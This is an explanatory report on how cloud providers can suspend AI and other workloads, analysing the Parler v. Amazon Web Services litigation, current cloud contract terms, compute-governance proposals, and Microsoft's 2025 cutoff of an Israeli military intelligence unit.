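# Cloud cutoffs and informal government pressure on AI workloads, from Amazon and Parler onward

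## How cloud providers and officials can stop an AI workload

Cloud providers rent out computers in their own data centres over the internet. Developers of large AI models depend on them for training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to users. Either task, when run on rented computers, is an AI workload. The provider controls the machines and can withdraw them, sometimes within hours, under contract terms the customer has accepted. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in this way in January 2021.

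A suspension stops service while the contract continues, and a termination ends the contract. Here, "cutoff" means either one, whoever prompted it. Who prompted a cutoff matters a good deal in US law. Officials who want an AI system stopped can issue an order, if a statute gives them the power, or informally pressure the provider to act under its own contract. Informal pressure is quicker and leaves less of a record. It may be lawful or may violate the First Amendment, depending on how officials apply it.

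### What developers rent, and from whom

Amazon launched the modern cloud business in 2006, as Ramzanali recounts in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), and Google and Microsoft followed within four years. The most basic product is infrastructure, which consists of processors, storage and network links on which customers run their own software. Providers also sell finished software and platforms, which add databases and tools to the infrastructure. Developers that train large models mostly rent infrastructure. A business that only wants to use a model can instead buy a hosted model service, in which the cloud provider runs the model and the customer sends it text and receives answers.

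Three companies dominate the cloud market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, followed by Oracle and Alibaba with 4 percent each, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Those figures include ordinary business computing as well as AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the AI hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

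A developer of this size cannot easily switch cloud providers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and few companies could replace much of that at short notice. Moving large datasets takes time, and Ramzanali adds that providers charge fees to move data out. Software tuned for one maker's chips also needs work before it runs well on another's.

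A cloud provider can also be an AI developer's shareholder and sales channel, as Amazon is for Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, which it called its primary provider for training and for "mission-critical workloads". Amazon invested a further $5 billion in Anthropic on top of an earlier $8 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come, and over 100,000 customers were running Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's hosted service. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds, so a cutoff by one of them would reduce its service without ending it, but a small developer with a single provider lacks that protection.

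### The switches

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of what providers can do to an AI customer, rates revoking a customer's account as "highly feasible" because providers control the hardware both physically and through software, and already use that control widely. According to a user's answer on Amazon's support forum, under the question *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, every command to the service fails, and the customer can reach neither its data nor its running machines. The user adds that Amazon does not immediately delete the data or shut the machines down, and that charges keep accruing.

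Developers save copies of a partly trained model at intervals so that they can resume training after a breakdown. If the provider suspends the account that holds all the copies, the developer cannot fetch them and resume training elsewhere.

Providers also have narrower options. Heim and colleagues mention turning off a single workload, reducing a customer's computing power, and slowing access during an investigation. Since the provider runs the firewalls, it can also block traffic between the machines and the internet. This would disrupt inference immediately, because users could no longer reach the model. It might have little effect on a training run, which Heim and colleagues expected to exchange little data with outside systems.

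The provider of a hosted model service can withdraw a model from every customer or cut off one customer's access to it. Microsoft describes how it handles the second case for the OpenAI models it hosts. After confirming abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend or terminate access if the abuse is severe or recurring, or if the customer fails to address it.

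### What a provider can see

A provider sees a lot about the size and shape of a customer's workload but very little of its content. The table summarizes what Heim and colleagues learned from providers' privacy policies, public material and interviews.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
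| Billing records | Type of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of a cluster (a group of linked machines) | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the workload | Code, training data, settings | Normally no, by design | The provider does not normally look |

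A provider can use billing records alone to estimate how much computing a customer has consumed. The formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies four numbers: a chip's peak operations per second, the fraction of that peak in use, the number of seconds the chips ran and the number of chips. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak for 30 days, would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This total is an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have split the time among several.

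Telling training from inference requires more than billing data, but it looks feasible. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the electricity use of a single Nvidia H200 chip in five-second recordings. From power draw alone, it distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in the classifier's training data. The task is harder in a data centre with thousands of chips and many customers, and Heim and colleagues had already warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

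None of these measurements identifies the model or what it can do. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider renting out bare machines could not single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers avoid doing that unless the customer agrees, maintenance requires it or the law compels them. Such a provider therefore cannot readily check an official's complaint about a dangerous model. It can ask the developer, take the official's word, or cut off more than the official complained about.

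With hosted services, by contrast, the provider knows which model it is running, and Microsoft processes what customers send and receive partly to monitor for breaches of its terms.

### Three routes to a cutoff

First, a provider can decide on its own to stop a workload. Cloud contracts include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do, and a provider that finds a breach can suspend or terminate service. A provider may act because of legal risk, safety, bad publicity or a quarrel with the customer. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could add rules on AI safety to their terms and enforce them without waiting for a regulator.

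The second way to stop an AI workload is a formal government order. It rests on a stated legal power, and the company it binds can usually ask a court to review it. Court orders and sanctions are familiar examples, but two less familiar ones also matter for AI. In an is-informed letter, the US Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. A supply-chain-risk designation is a Pentagon finding, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Neither gives the government a general power to switch off a model in a data centre.

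Heim and his co-authors wanted the law to go further. When they wrote, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force. It told the Commerce Department to have cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those training very large models. Under the order and its proposed rules, the government could make a provider restrict an account only where foreign customers had a record of malicious cyber activity. Heim and his co-authors found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and the powers did not cover models developed in the United States.

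Their remedy was to treat providers as regulatory intermediaries, much as governments already use banks and airlines. Providers would secure the systems they host, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers report about their work, and enforce the rules. For example, they could refuse to supply a very large training run until the developer showed it had notified the government. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

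Later proposals made the idea stricter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to deny large-scale computing to customers who have not proved their identity and described their projects. It models this rule on banking, where the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have providers report each customer's total computing use to the Commerce Department or accredited auditors twice a year. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers extending such duties from training to inference. That would be harder because training involves a few large customers running long jobs, while inference involves a great many small requests, many sent by other programs.

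There are serious objections to this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several or move it abroad. Privacy is another obstacle, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Some models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on any suitable hardware. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open-weight models make control through cloud providers partly obsolete. This objection is strongest for models already in circulation and much weaker for a closed model that its developer runs on a million rented chips.

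The third route is informal pressure, which needs no such scheme. An official phones an executive, writes a letter or criticises the company in public to get a private company to act against a third party or its speech. This is usually called jawboning. *Jawboning against Speech* (Duffield 2022), a policy analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the methods as "bullying, threatening, and cajoling". It is about social media, but cloud providers are open to the same pressure because they are also intermediaries, companies on which other people's speech or business depends.

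Informal pressure on a cloud provider works because officials hold formal powers over the company. An official with no authority to order a cutoff may still be able to withhold a contract, refuse an export licence or open an investigation, so the provider has to consider that official's request carefully. These powers need not have anything to do with AI. Cloud companies store classified government data, and by 2024 competition authorities in the United States and Britain were examining their ties to AI developers, as Heim and colleagues noted.

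### The basic legal rules

The First Amendment protects speech only from government restriction, so a customer has no First Amendment claim against a provider that drops it on its own initiative. The customer would have to base any claim on the contract or another law, such as antitrust.

Officials may try to persuade a private company to suppress someone else's speech, but they may not coerce it. The company is free to reject advice or argument, but pressure becomes coercion when it conveys a threat of government punishment, even implicitly. Courts developed their tests for telling persuasion from coercion mostly in disputes over other kinds of intermediaries. A person whom the government punishes directly for protected speech can bring a retaliation claim, which does not require showing that officials pressured a third party.

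To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused (traceability) and that the court can remedy (redressability). Both are hard to show in a jawboning case, because the company that caused the injury directly is usually not the defendant. The official did not cause the loss if the provider would have cut the customer off anyway, and a court order against the official would not remedy the loss if the provider would still refuse to take the customer back.

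Lawsuits take months or years, and a developer without computers may not last that long. It can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that requires or forbids certain conduct until the case is decided. A judge weighs four factors: whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer harm that later compensation could not repair, whether it would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it, and whether the order would serve the public interest. The remedy is exceptional, and the plaintiff has to show that it is justified.

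### Official, provider, developer, user

An official's reasons for wanting the system stopped may range from a real danger to a political grudge. The official has free-speech rights as a private citizen, and in office may argue and criticise on the government's behalf. But the office does not give the official a right to punish protected speech through a cloud provider's contract with its customer.

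The provider has the contractual right to cut off a customer and, if officials coerce it, its own grounds to sue them. It often doesn't want to sue, because one customer's fees may be small compared with its government business, and a lawsuit would antagonise the people who award government contracts. It has more reason to sue if the customer is as large as Anthropic or if it has invested in the customer. Some providers also build models that compete with their customers' models. This gives them a commercial reason to welcome a cutoff and makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the provider or the officials initiated it.

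The developer loses the most and has the strongest motive to fight the cutoff. It can bring a contract claim against the provider and a constitutional claim against the official, but the evidence for the second may be in calls and messages between the provider and the official. The developer may also be reluctant to sue a provider it wants to rent from again.

Hospitals, hobbyists and other users of the model usually have a contract with the developer or with the seller of a hosted service, but not with the cloud provider that runs the model. The service may stop responding without warning, and to sue the official who pressured the provider, users would have to trace their loss through both the provider and the developer.

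## Amazon's suspension of Parler and the failed injunction

Parler, founded in 2018, described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter. It reviewed posts only after someone complained about them. In June 2018 it signed a customer agreement with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud subsidiary, which hosted its website and apps until suspending service in January 2021. Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order the service restored, but Judge Barbara Rothstein refused after reviewing the contract clause by clause.

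### From the first complaints to the ruling

Parler grew quickly around the November 2020 presidential election. Amazon Web Services said in its *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021) that reports of threatening posts began in mid-November. According to Rothstein's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Amazon said that it had raised the problem repeatedly and that Parler had not responded promptly or adequately.

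Parler described a friendlier relationship in its *Complaint* (2021), filed in a Washington state court that March, and said it had promptly dealt with everything Amazon flagged. In December an Amazon account manager had written that he was "definitely in this journey with you" on abuse reports, and on 7 January Amazon called a complaint from the day before "resolved". Both companies' accounts could be true, because Parler was talking about posts Amazon had already found, while Amazon doubted that Parler could keep up with new ones.

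On 6 January supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, and on 8 January Twitter and Facebook banned him. Users then joined Parler in large numbers. Parler (2021) said in its reply to Amazon's brief that the surge knocked the site offline for seven hours and left a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence". It said it had cut the backlog to about 1,000 by the end of Sunday 10 January, but Amazon had already given notice of the suspension by then.

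| Pacific time, January 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 9, 5:19 pm | Amazon emails Parler that it will suspend the account |
| Sunday 10, 11:59 pm | Time Amazon set for the suspension |
| Monday 11, about 12:10 am | Service stops |
| Monday 11, morning | Parler sues and asks for an emergency order |
| Tuesday 12 | Amazon files its opposition |
| Wednesday 13 | Parler files its reply |
| Thursday 14 | Rothstein holds a hearing by video |
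| Thursday 21 | Rothstein denies the injunction |

Amazon emailed Parler just under 31 hours before the cutoff, according to the times in Parler's complaint. In the email, Amazon wrote that Parler had no "effective process to comply with the AWS terms of service" and posed "a very real risk to public safety".

Parler sought a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and sometimes without hearing the other side. But its lawyer had not certified any attempt to notify Amazon, which the federal rules require. Judge Rothstein ordered Parler to give notice, took written arguments from both companies and, with their agreement, treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction. She ruled ten days after Parler sued, which is fast for a court, but Parler was offline the whole time.

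### Why the 30-day cure period did not help

Parler based its contract claim on § 7.2(b)(i) of the agreement, which lets either party terminate for a "material breach" that remains uncured 30 days after notice. Amazon had given Parler about a day's notice. Parler argued that Amazon owed it the rest of the 30 days to fix its moderation or find another host.

Rothstein rejected this by reading the clause together with four other provisions:

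1. Under § 4.2, Parler had to "ensure" that its content, and its users' use of that content, did not violate Amazon's policies.
2. Amazon's acceptable-use policy was one of them. It barred activities that "may be harmful to others" and content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable". Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke this policy, which put Parler itself in breach.
3. Under § 6, Amazon could suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it determined that the customer was in breach.
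4. Under § 7.2(b)(ii), Amazon could also terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend under § 6.

The 30-day period therefore applied only if Amazon chose to terminate under § 7.2(b)(i), and Amazon had a quicker clause available. Parler's progress on the backlog might have counted as a cure under § 7.2(b)(i), but the quicker clause did not require Amazon to offer a chance to cure. The quicker clause was also easier to invoke, since § 6 required a breach but not a material one.

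The companies also disagreed about whether the cutoff was a suspension or a termination. Amazon said it had only suspended the account. Parler replied that the contract allowed only a "temporary" suspension and that nothing about this one was temporary. Amazon's email had offered help in moving Parler's data to other servers, and Parler said Amazon staff had told it by phone that there was nothing Parler could do to get its service back. These facts make the cutoff look much more like a termination. But Rothstein held that the difference was "not material" at that stage, because the contract let Amazon do either in the same circumstances.

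Parler brought better contract arguments to the state court in March. It now denied breaching the contract, arguing that "ensure" could not sensibly mean preventing every bad post, because no social network can do that. It also said that Amazon had known from the start how Parler moderated and had never called the method a violation. Finally, Parler invoked the rule that courts should not read one clause of a contract in a way that makes another pointless. It argued that if Amazon could always terminate immediately for any breach, it would never need to give anyone 30 days.

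That last argument fairly describes Amazon's side of the agreement, but it doesn't quite show that the 30-day clause is pointless. The clause also covers a customer that wants to terminate over a breach by Amazon, and § 7.2(b)(ii) doesn't let the customer skip the 30-day period. Rothstein did not consider these arguments in January, when Parler had relied on the 30-day clause without addressing the next clause.

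### The antitrust and interference claims

Parler also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, requires proof of an agreement and of an unreasonable restraint of trade. Parler inferred the agreement from three circumstances: Amazon had announced a large contract with Twitter on 15 December 2020, it acted against Parler just as Trump's followers were leaving Twitter, and it took no action over violent posts on Twitter.

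Rothstein called this evidence "dwindlingly slight". She also had sworn testimony against it in Amazon Web Services' *Declaration of Redacted Amazon Executive 1 In Opposition* (2021). The unnamed executive testified that, to the executive's knowledge, Amazon and Twitter had never discussed Parler, and that the last conversation with anyone at Twitter was around 11 December and concerned only the coming press announcement.

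Rothstein also found that the comparison with Twitter failed because Amazon did not yet host Twitter's feed and so could not have suspended it. She went slightly further than the evidence when she wrote that Amazon provided Twitter with no hosting at all, since the executive had denied only hosting the feed. Amazon's own press release, which Parler later quoted, described a decade of supplying Twitter with storage and computing for images, videos and advertising. Correcting this would not have saved the claim, because Parler still had no evidence of an agreement.

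Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* pointed to another weakness in Parler's case. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had sworn that the company approached at least six other "extremely large" providers, which suggests that Amazon had plenty of competitors. But they all turned Parler down, so the competition did little to help it.

The third claim was that Amazon had wrongfully interfered with Parler's relationships with its users, who Parler said numbered 15 million. Under Washington law, such a claim requires, among other things, an improper purpose or improper means, and a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not meet that requirement. This claim failed like the other two because Rothstein thought Amazon had probably acted within the contract, and Parler offered only speculation about Amazon's motives.

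### Why possible ruin was not enough

Parler had to satisfy all four parts of the test for a preliminary injunction, and it had already failed the first by not showing that it was likely to win. Rothstein could have stopped there, but she went on to the other three because of what she called the gravity of the issues.

Parler argued that the cutoff would cause irreparable harm because it threatened the company with "extinction". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held that the threat of being driven out of business can qualify as irreparable harm, and Rothstein accepted that Parler's injuries "may be irreparable". But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court had required plaintiffs to show that such harm is likely, not just possible. Amazon disputed that Parler was likely to go out of business, and Rothstein made no finding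 on that question.

The judge noted that Parler had weakened its case by conceding in its reply that damages could compensate for "much of that harm." In the same passage, Parler had argued that the money would come too late because the publicity had driven off the other hosts it needed to survive. At the hearing, it added that it could not afford to litigate to the end, Paul Alan Levy reported in *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. Levy, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, called this an imaginative argument. Any small company in Parler's position would face the same difficulty, but even certain ruin would not have entitled Parler to an injunction on claims it was likely to lose.

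A plaintiff with a weaker case may still win an injunction in the Ninth Circuit if it raises "serious questions" about the merits, the hardships tip sharply in its favor, and it meets the tests on irreparable harm and the public interest. Rothstein found that Parler's allegations were inaccurate and unsupported, and so raised no serious questions. She also found that the hardships did not tip sharply toward Parler, because although it stood to lose more money, an injunction would have prevented Amazon from stopping the use of its services to promote violence. Amazon's lawyer had told her that prosecutors were already citing Parler posts in criminal cases, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021).

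The *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* ends by considering the public interest. Parler had invoked fair competition and the enforcement of contracts, but these could help it only if Amazon had likely competed unfairly or broken its contract. Rothstein also reasoned that Parler's improved moderation system was not ready, so restoring service at once would bring back the kind of posts that had led to the cutoff. Two weeks after the riot, she rejected "any suggestion" that the public interest favoured making Amazon host them. A customer with less inflammatory users, or one cut off at a calmer time, might do better on this factor.

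The ruling was preliminary, and Rothstein stressed that she was not dismissing Parler's claims. Neither side had yet been through discovery, the stage at which each must hand over relevant documents. Rothstein also did not discuss Amazon's defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what users post and how the services moderate it. Amazon argued that Section 230 could defeat some antitrust claims, an argument Levy described as disturbing.

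Parler made no First Amendment claim, and Rothstein observed that it could have no such claim against a private company. Amazon welcomed the ruling, saying that "this was not a case about free speech", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge says Amazon won’t have to restore Parler web service* (2021). The decision therefore does not show what would have happened if Parler had sued an official for pressing Amazon to act.

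### Other hosts, and a second lawsuit

Apple and Google had both removed Parler's app from their stores before Amazon acted, according to Dolmetsch and Day (2021), in *Parler sues Amazon over removal from servers after Capitol riot*. After the six large providers refused it, Parler put up a bare-bones page with the help of DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned web security service. The social network itself was harder to restore. Matze said the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Dead end for Parler*.

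MyNorthwest reported that Parler's website and app came back in mid-February through SkySilk, a cloud company in Los Angeles. Parler had been offline for more than a month, at what it considered the most promising moment in its history. It later alleged that it had been about to raise money at a $1 billion valuation and had permanently lost tens of millions of current and future users, though no court had tested those figures.

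The first lawsuit ended soon afterwards. An amended complaint was originally due on 16 February, according to the docket published by Justia, a legal information site. Parler obtained a two-week extension, then asked to drop the case on the new deadline, 2 March, without giving a reason, as PYMNTS reported in *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon*. The dismissal was "without prejudice", which left Parler free to sue again, and it did so in King County Superior Court the same day.

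The new complaint had 15 counts and sought damages but not renewed hosting. It dropped the federal antitrust claim and included claims for defamation, unfair competition, breach of contract and violation of a Seattle ordinance that bars businesses from discriminating in contracting based on political ideology. The ordinance claim is unusual because it does not require government involvement in the cutoff. It gives a customer a way to challenge political discrimination by a private provider, at least in a city with such a law.

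Law Street Media (2021) reported that Amazon moved the case to federal court on 3 March. Parler asked to have it sent back. *Catching Up on the Parler v. AWS Dispute* (2021), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggested that Parler preferred state court because its judges are generally thought friendlier to plaintiffs and sometimes let a case run longer before dismissing it. Rothstein eventually returned the case to King County, in an order she sealed to protect information about Parler's ownership, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court*. The order did not decide whether Amazon had broken the contract.

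### Did officials press Amazon?

At least one member of Congress publicly asked for the cutoff. On 8 January Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote on Twitter that Amazon "should deny Parler services until Jan 21" unless Parler committed to removing posts that incited violence around the presidential inauguration. Amazon sent its notice about a day later. Parler quoted the tweet in its second complaint and added that Amazon "obliged".

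Parler also quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, who that same evening attributed the technology companies' new strictness to "a shift in the political winds". He wrote this before Amazon gave notice, so he can only have meant other companies' actions. Parler's remaining examples were older and broader, and none of the remarks it quoted from them was about Parler. In 2019 Representative Cedric Richmond, who by January 2021 was about to become a White House adviser, had told technology companies that they had "better" restrict harmful content or face swift and strong regulation. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had suggested that the companies might lose the protection of Section 230. A House subcommittee that questioned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in 2020 later proposed severe antitrust measures.

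These statements show that Amazon had reason to care what Democrats in Washington thought of it, but they are weak evidence that any official caused the cutoff. Parler argued that it was "no coincidence" that Amazon acted only after the Georgia elections in early January gave Democrats control of the Senate. But the Capitol riot came the day after those elections and explains the timing at least as well. Google had already removed the app. An employee group at Amazon was publicly demanding that the company drop Parler, and Parler had told the federal court that Amazon gave in to its staff "the same day". Parler's second complaint gave several more motives, including Twitter's business, competition for advertising and Amazon's own politics.

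Khanna's tweet also reads as persuasion. He named no penalty, and a single congressman has no power to impose one. He asked for a conditional break of less than two weeks, but Amazon's suspension had no end date.

Private pressure would be different, but Parler described no call, letter or meeting in which an official raised Parler with Amazon. Rothstein ruled before any discovery, which might have revealed such contact. By contrast, a senator's staff had contacted Amazon before it removed WikiLeaks in 2010. Parler itself stated in its complaint that Amazon had not acted under any federal or state law and that Parler sought nothing from any official whose statements "may have played a role".

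### Whether the contract protects the customer at all

*Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Goldman's blog, contains two opinions on the contract. His co-blogger, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani, thought Parler's case was weak but wrote that the result on the contract "felt unfair". He argued that if a contract has a 30-day notice period, both sides should have to keep to it unless something exceptional happens. He also doubted that Amazon treated its customers alike. He said companies often leave obvious violations alone, as anyone who has tried to get content removed from a platform knows, and he had no doubt that current events and public relations had prompted Amazon to act this time.

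Parler made a similar complaint in stronger terms. It had to accept Amazon's standard terms without negotiation, and Amazon could change them at any time by posting a new version. Every service that carries its users' posts will eventually carry one that breaks the acceptable-use policy. Parler said that, under Amazon's reading of the terms, such customers are always in breach and Amazon can choose when to act.

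Goldman answered that the provider carries risks too. Once Amazon knew that people were using Parler to incite violence, it could have faced legal trouble for continuing to serve it, and Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal prosecution. Politicians and the public might also have attacked Amazon for doing nothing. A compulsory 30-day wait would have kept Parler on Amazon's servers through the inauguration on 20 January. Goldman added that terms like these are standard among hosts and that Amazon may have had to pass on similar rules from its own internet suppliers. He also said that a business should never depend on one supplier for a critical service.

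The argument from risk is a good reason to let a provider suspend a customer quickly in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to let the provider drop the customer permanently on the same terms, with no duty to take it back once the danger has passed. The advice to use several suppliers also has limits, because a second host would have helped Parler only if it had been willing to keep Parler as a customer, and six large hosts were not.

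Rothstein's reading of the contract is only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, but it bears directly on informal government pressure. If a customer is responsible for everything its users do, it has probably already broken a rule, so an official who wants the customer removed can urge the provider to enforce its contract rather than break it.

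## Cloud terms today and Microsoft's 2025 cutoff of an Israeli military unit

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has since narrowed the clause that decided the Parler case. In 2021 it could suspend a customer for any breach and terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Under the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated on 1 June, it can suspend a customer for a breach only if the breach is "material". It can terminate immediately for that breach only if the customer cannot fix it or has not fixed it within 30 days.

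A customer like Parler could now argue that it has 30 days to repair its moderation before losing the contract, but it would be offline during that time. It would also still have to "ensure" that its users follow AWS's policies, and AWS can end any contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. AWS's list of revisions, *What's Changed* (2026), does not mention the narrower clause and describes several rewrites from 2022 and 2023 as making the agreement "easier to read". A version dated 14 August 2026 kept the wording on material breach, according to *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

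### What the standard terms allow

Standard terms vary widely in how much time they give a customer to fix a problem. Microsoft's *Online Subscription Agreement*, which covers its Azure cloud, dates from March 2019, and Microsoft also has a newer customer agreement. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, last modified its *Terms of Service* (2022) in June 2022. For Google, the table draws on Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* and the May 2026 terms of Google's Maps Platform, as recorded by ConductAtlas.

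| | AWS (June 2026) | Microsoft Azure (March 2019) | Google (guidelines undated; Maps terms May 2026) | CoreWeave (June 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Material breach, security risk, possible fraud or liability, non-payment, insolvency | Any breach of terms or policy, non-payment, unanswered infringement claims, unauthorised access to data | Breach of policy or terms | Material breach on a prepaid or reserved order, late payment |
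| Notice | AWS suspends "immediately upon notice" | Before suspension, unless Microsoft reasonably sees a need to act at once | Email to the project's owners | CoreWeave may suspend "immediately" on finding a breach |
| Time to cure | 30 days after suspension, if a cure is possible | 60 days after suspension | 24 hours before suspension (Maps terms) | None stated |
| Government requests and legal risk | AWS may terminate to comply with "requests of governmental entities" | Not a listed ground for suspension | Google may suspend if the law requires it to act (Maps terms) | CoreWeave may disclose data on a "valid governmental request"; no clause on cutoffs |
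| Stored data | No promised retrieval period if AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request | Microsoft may terminate after the 60 days and delete data "without any retention period" | Users lose access to the suspended project | Up to 30 days for recovery after an account closes |

The Maps Platform's 24-hour period shows how Google has written such a clause, but it gives AI customers no rights because Maps is a separate product. Google has also been tightening its cloud terms. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) records a September change that widened the grounds for suspending customers who pose "financial or behavioral risks". Google may now bill a full month's use for "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to get around usage limits.

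Microsoft's old agreement protects the customer best. It limits a suspension to "the minimum necessary part" of the service and to the time the problem lasts. AWS's agreement has neither limit. It calls suspension "temporary" but sets no deadline for restoring service after the customer has fixed the problem. CoreWeave keeps the most discretion over what counts as a violation. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) describes the list of forbidden uses as "not exhaustive" and lets the company act against uses not on the list.

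The most important wording in the table for informal pressure is in AWS's termination clause, which covers complying with "the law or requests of governmental entities". This suggests that a request counts even if AWS is legally free to refuse it. A phone call from an official asking AWS to drop a customer would arguably qualify. AWS set a higher bar for disclosing a customer's content to a government, which it promises not to do unless the law or a "binding order" makes that necessary.

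That clause would help AWS if the customer sued for breach of contract, but it would not help the official, because a contract between two companies cannot authorise the government to coerce either of them. The clause also covers only termination. To suspend a customer at an official's request, AWS would need another of its contractual grounds, such as a reasonable finding that the customer's activity could expose AWS or someone else to liability.

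A customer that proves a wrongful cutoff can recover little under any of the three contracts. AWS, Microsoft and CoreWeave each limit damages to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and each excludes indirect losses. AWS and Microsoft also exclude lost profits. AWS also excludes damages for the value of the customer's content and for the unavailability of the service, which is the whole injury in a suspension.

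### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer in 2025 without looking at the customer's data. Israel's defence ministry buys software, cloud storage and AI services, including language translation, from Microsoft. After employees and members of the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts. In May it said the reviews, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

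On 6 August The Guardian published a more precise allegation about Unit 8200, the Israeli military's elite spy agency. Its sources said the military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system collected millions of calls a day, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using Azure to store such recordings. On 15 August the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

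On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services used by a unit of the ministry. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported "elements" of The Guardian's report. Smith cited the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services as examples.

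Any cloud provider has such records about an AI customer, but it can learn little from them about what the customer is doing. Microsoft presumably had much of this information in May, when it found no violation. It reached a different conclusion only after outsiders told it what to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources "had information we could not access" because of Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers.

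The unit lost only some of its cloud storage and AI services, according to extracts from The Guardian in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but did not list them, and Microsoft has not published what the unit could still use. The ministry as a whole remained a customer for software, Azure and AI services, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

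The cutoff probably came too late to affect the recordings. According to the same extracts, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Parler, by contrast, had found six large hosts unwilling to take it. A government with a large budget is a much more attractive customer, and if it can move its data before the provider finishes investigating, it loses mainly the convenience of the old service.

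Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not report an answer. The company promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them and to set clearer rules for employees who hold foreign security clearances. It had also opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously.

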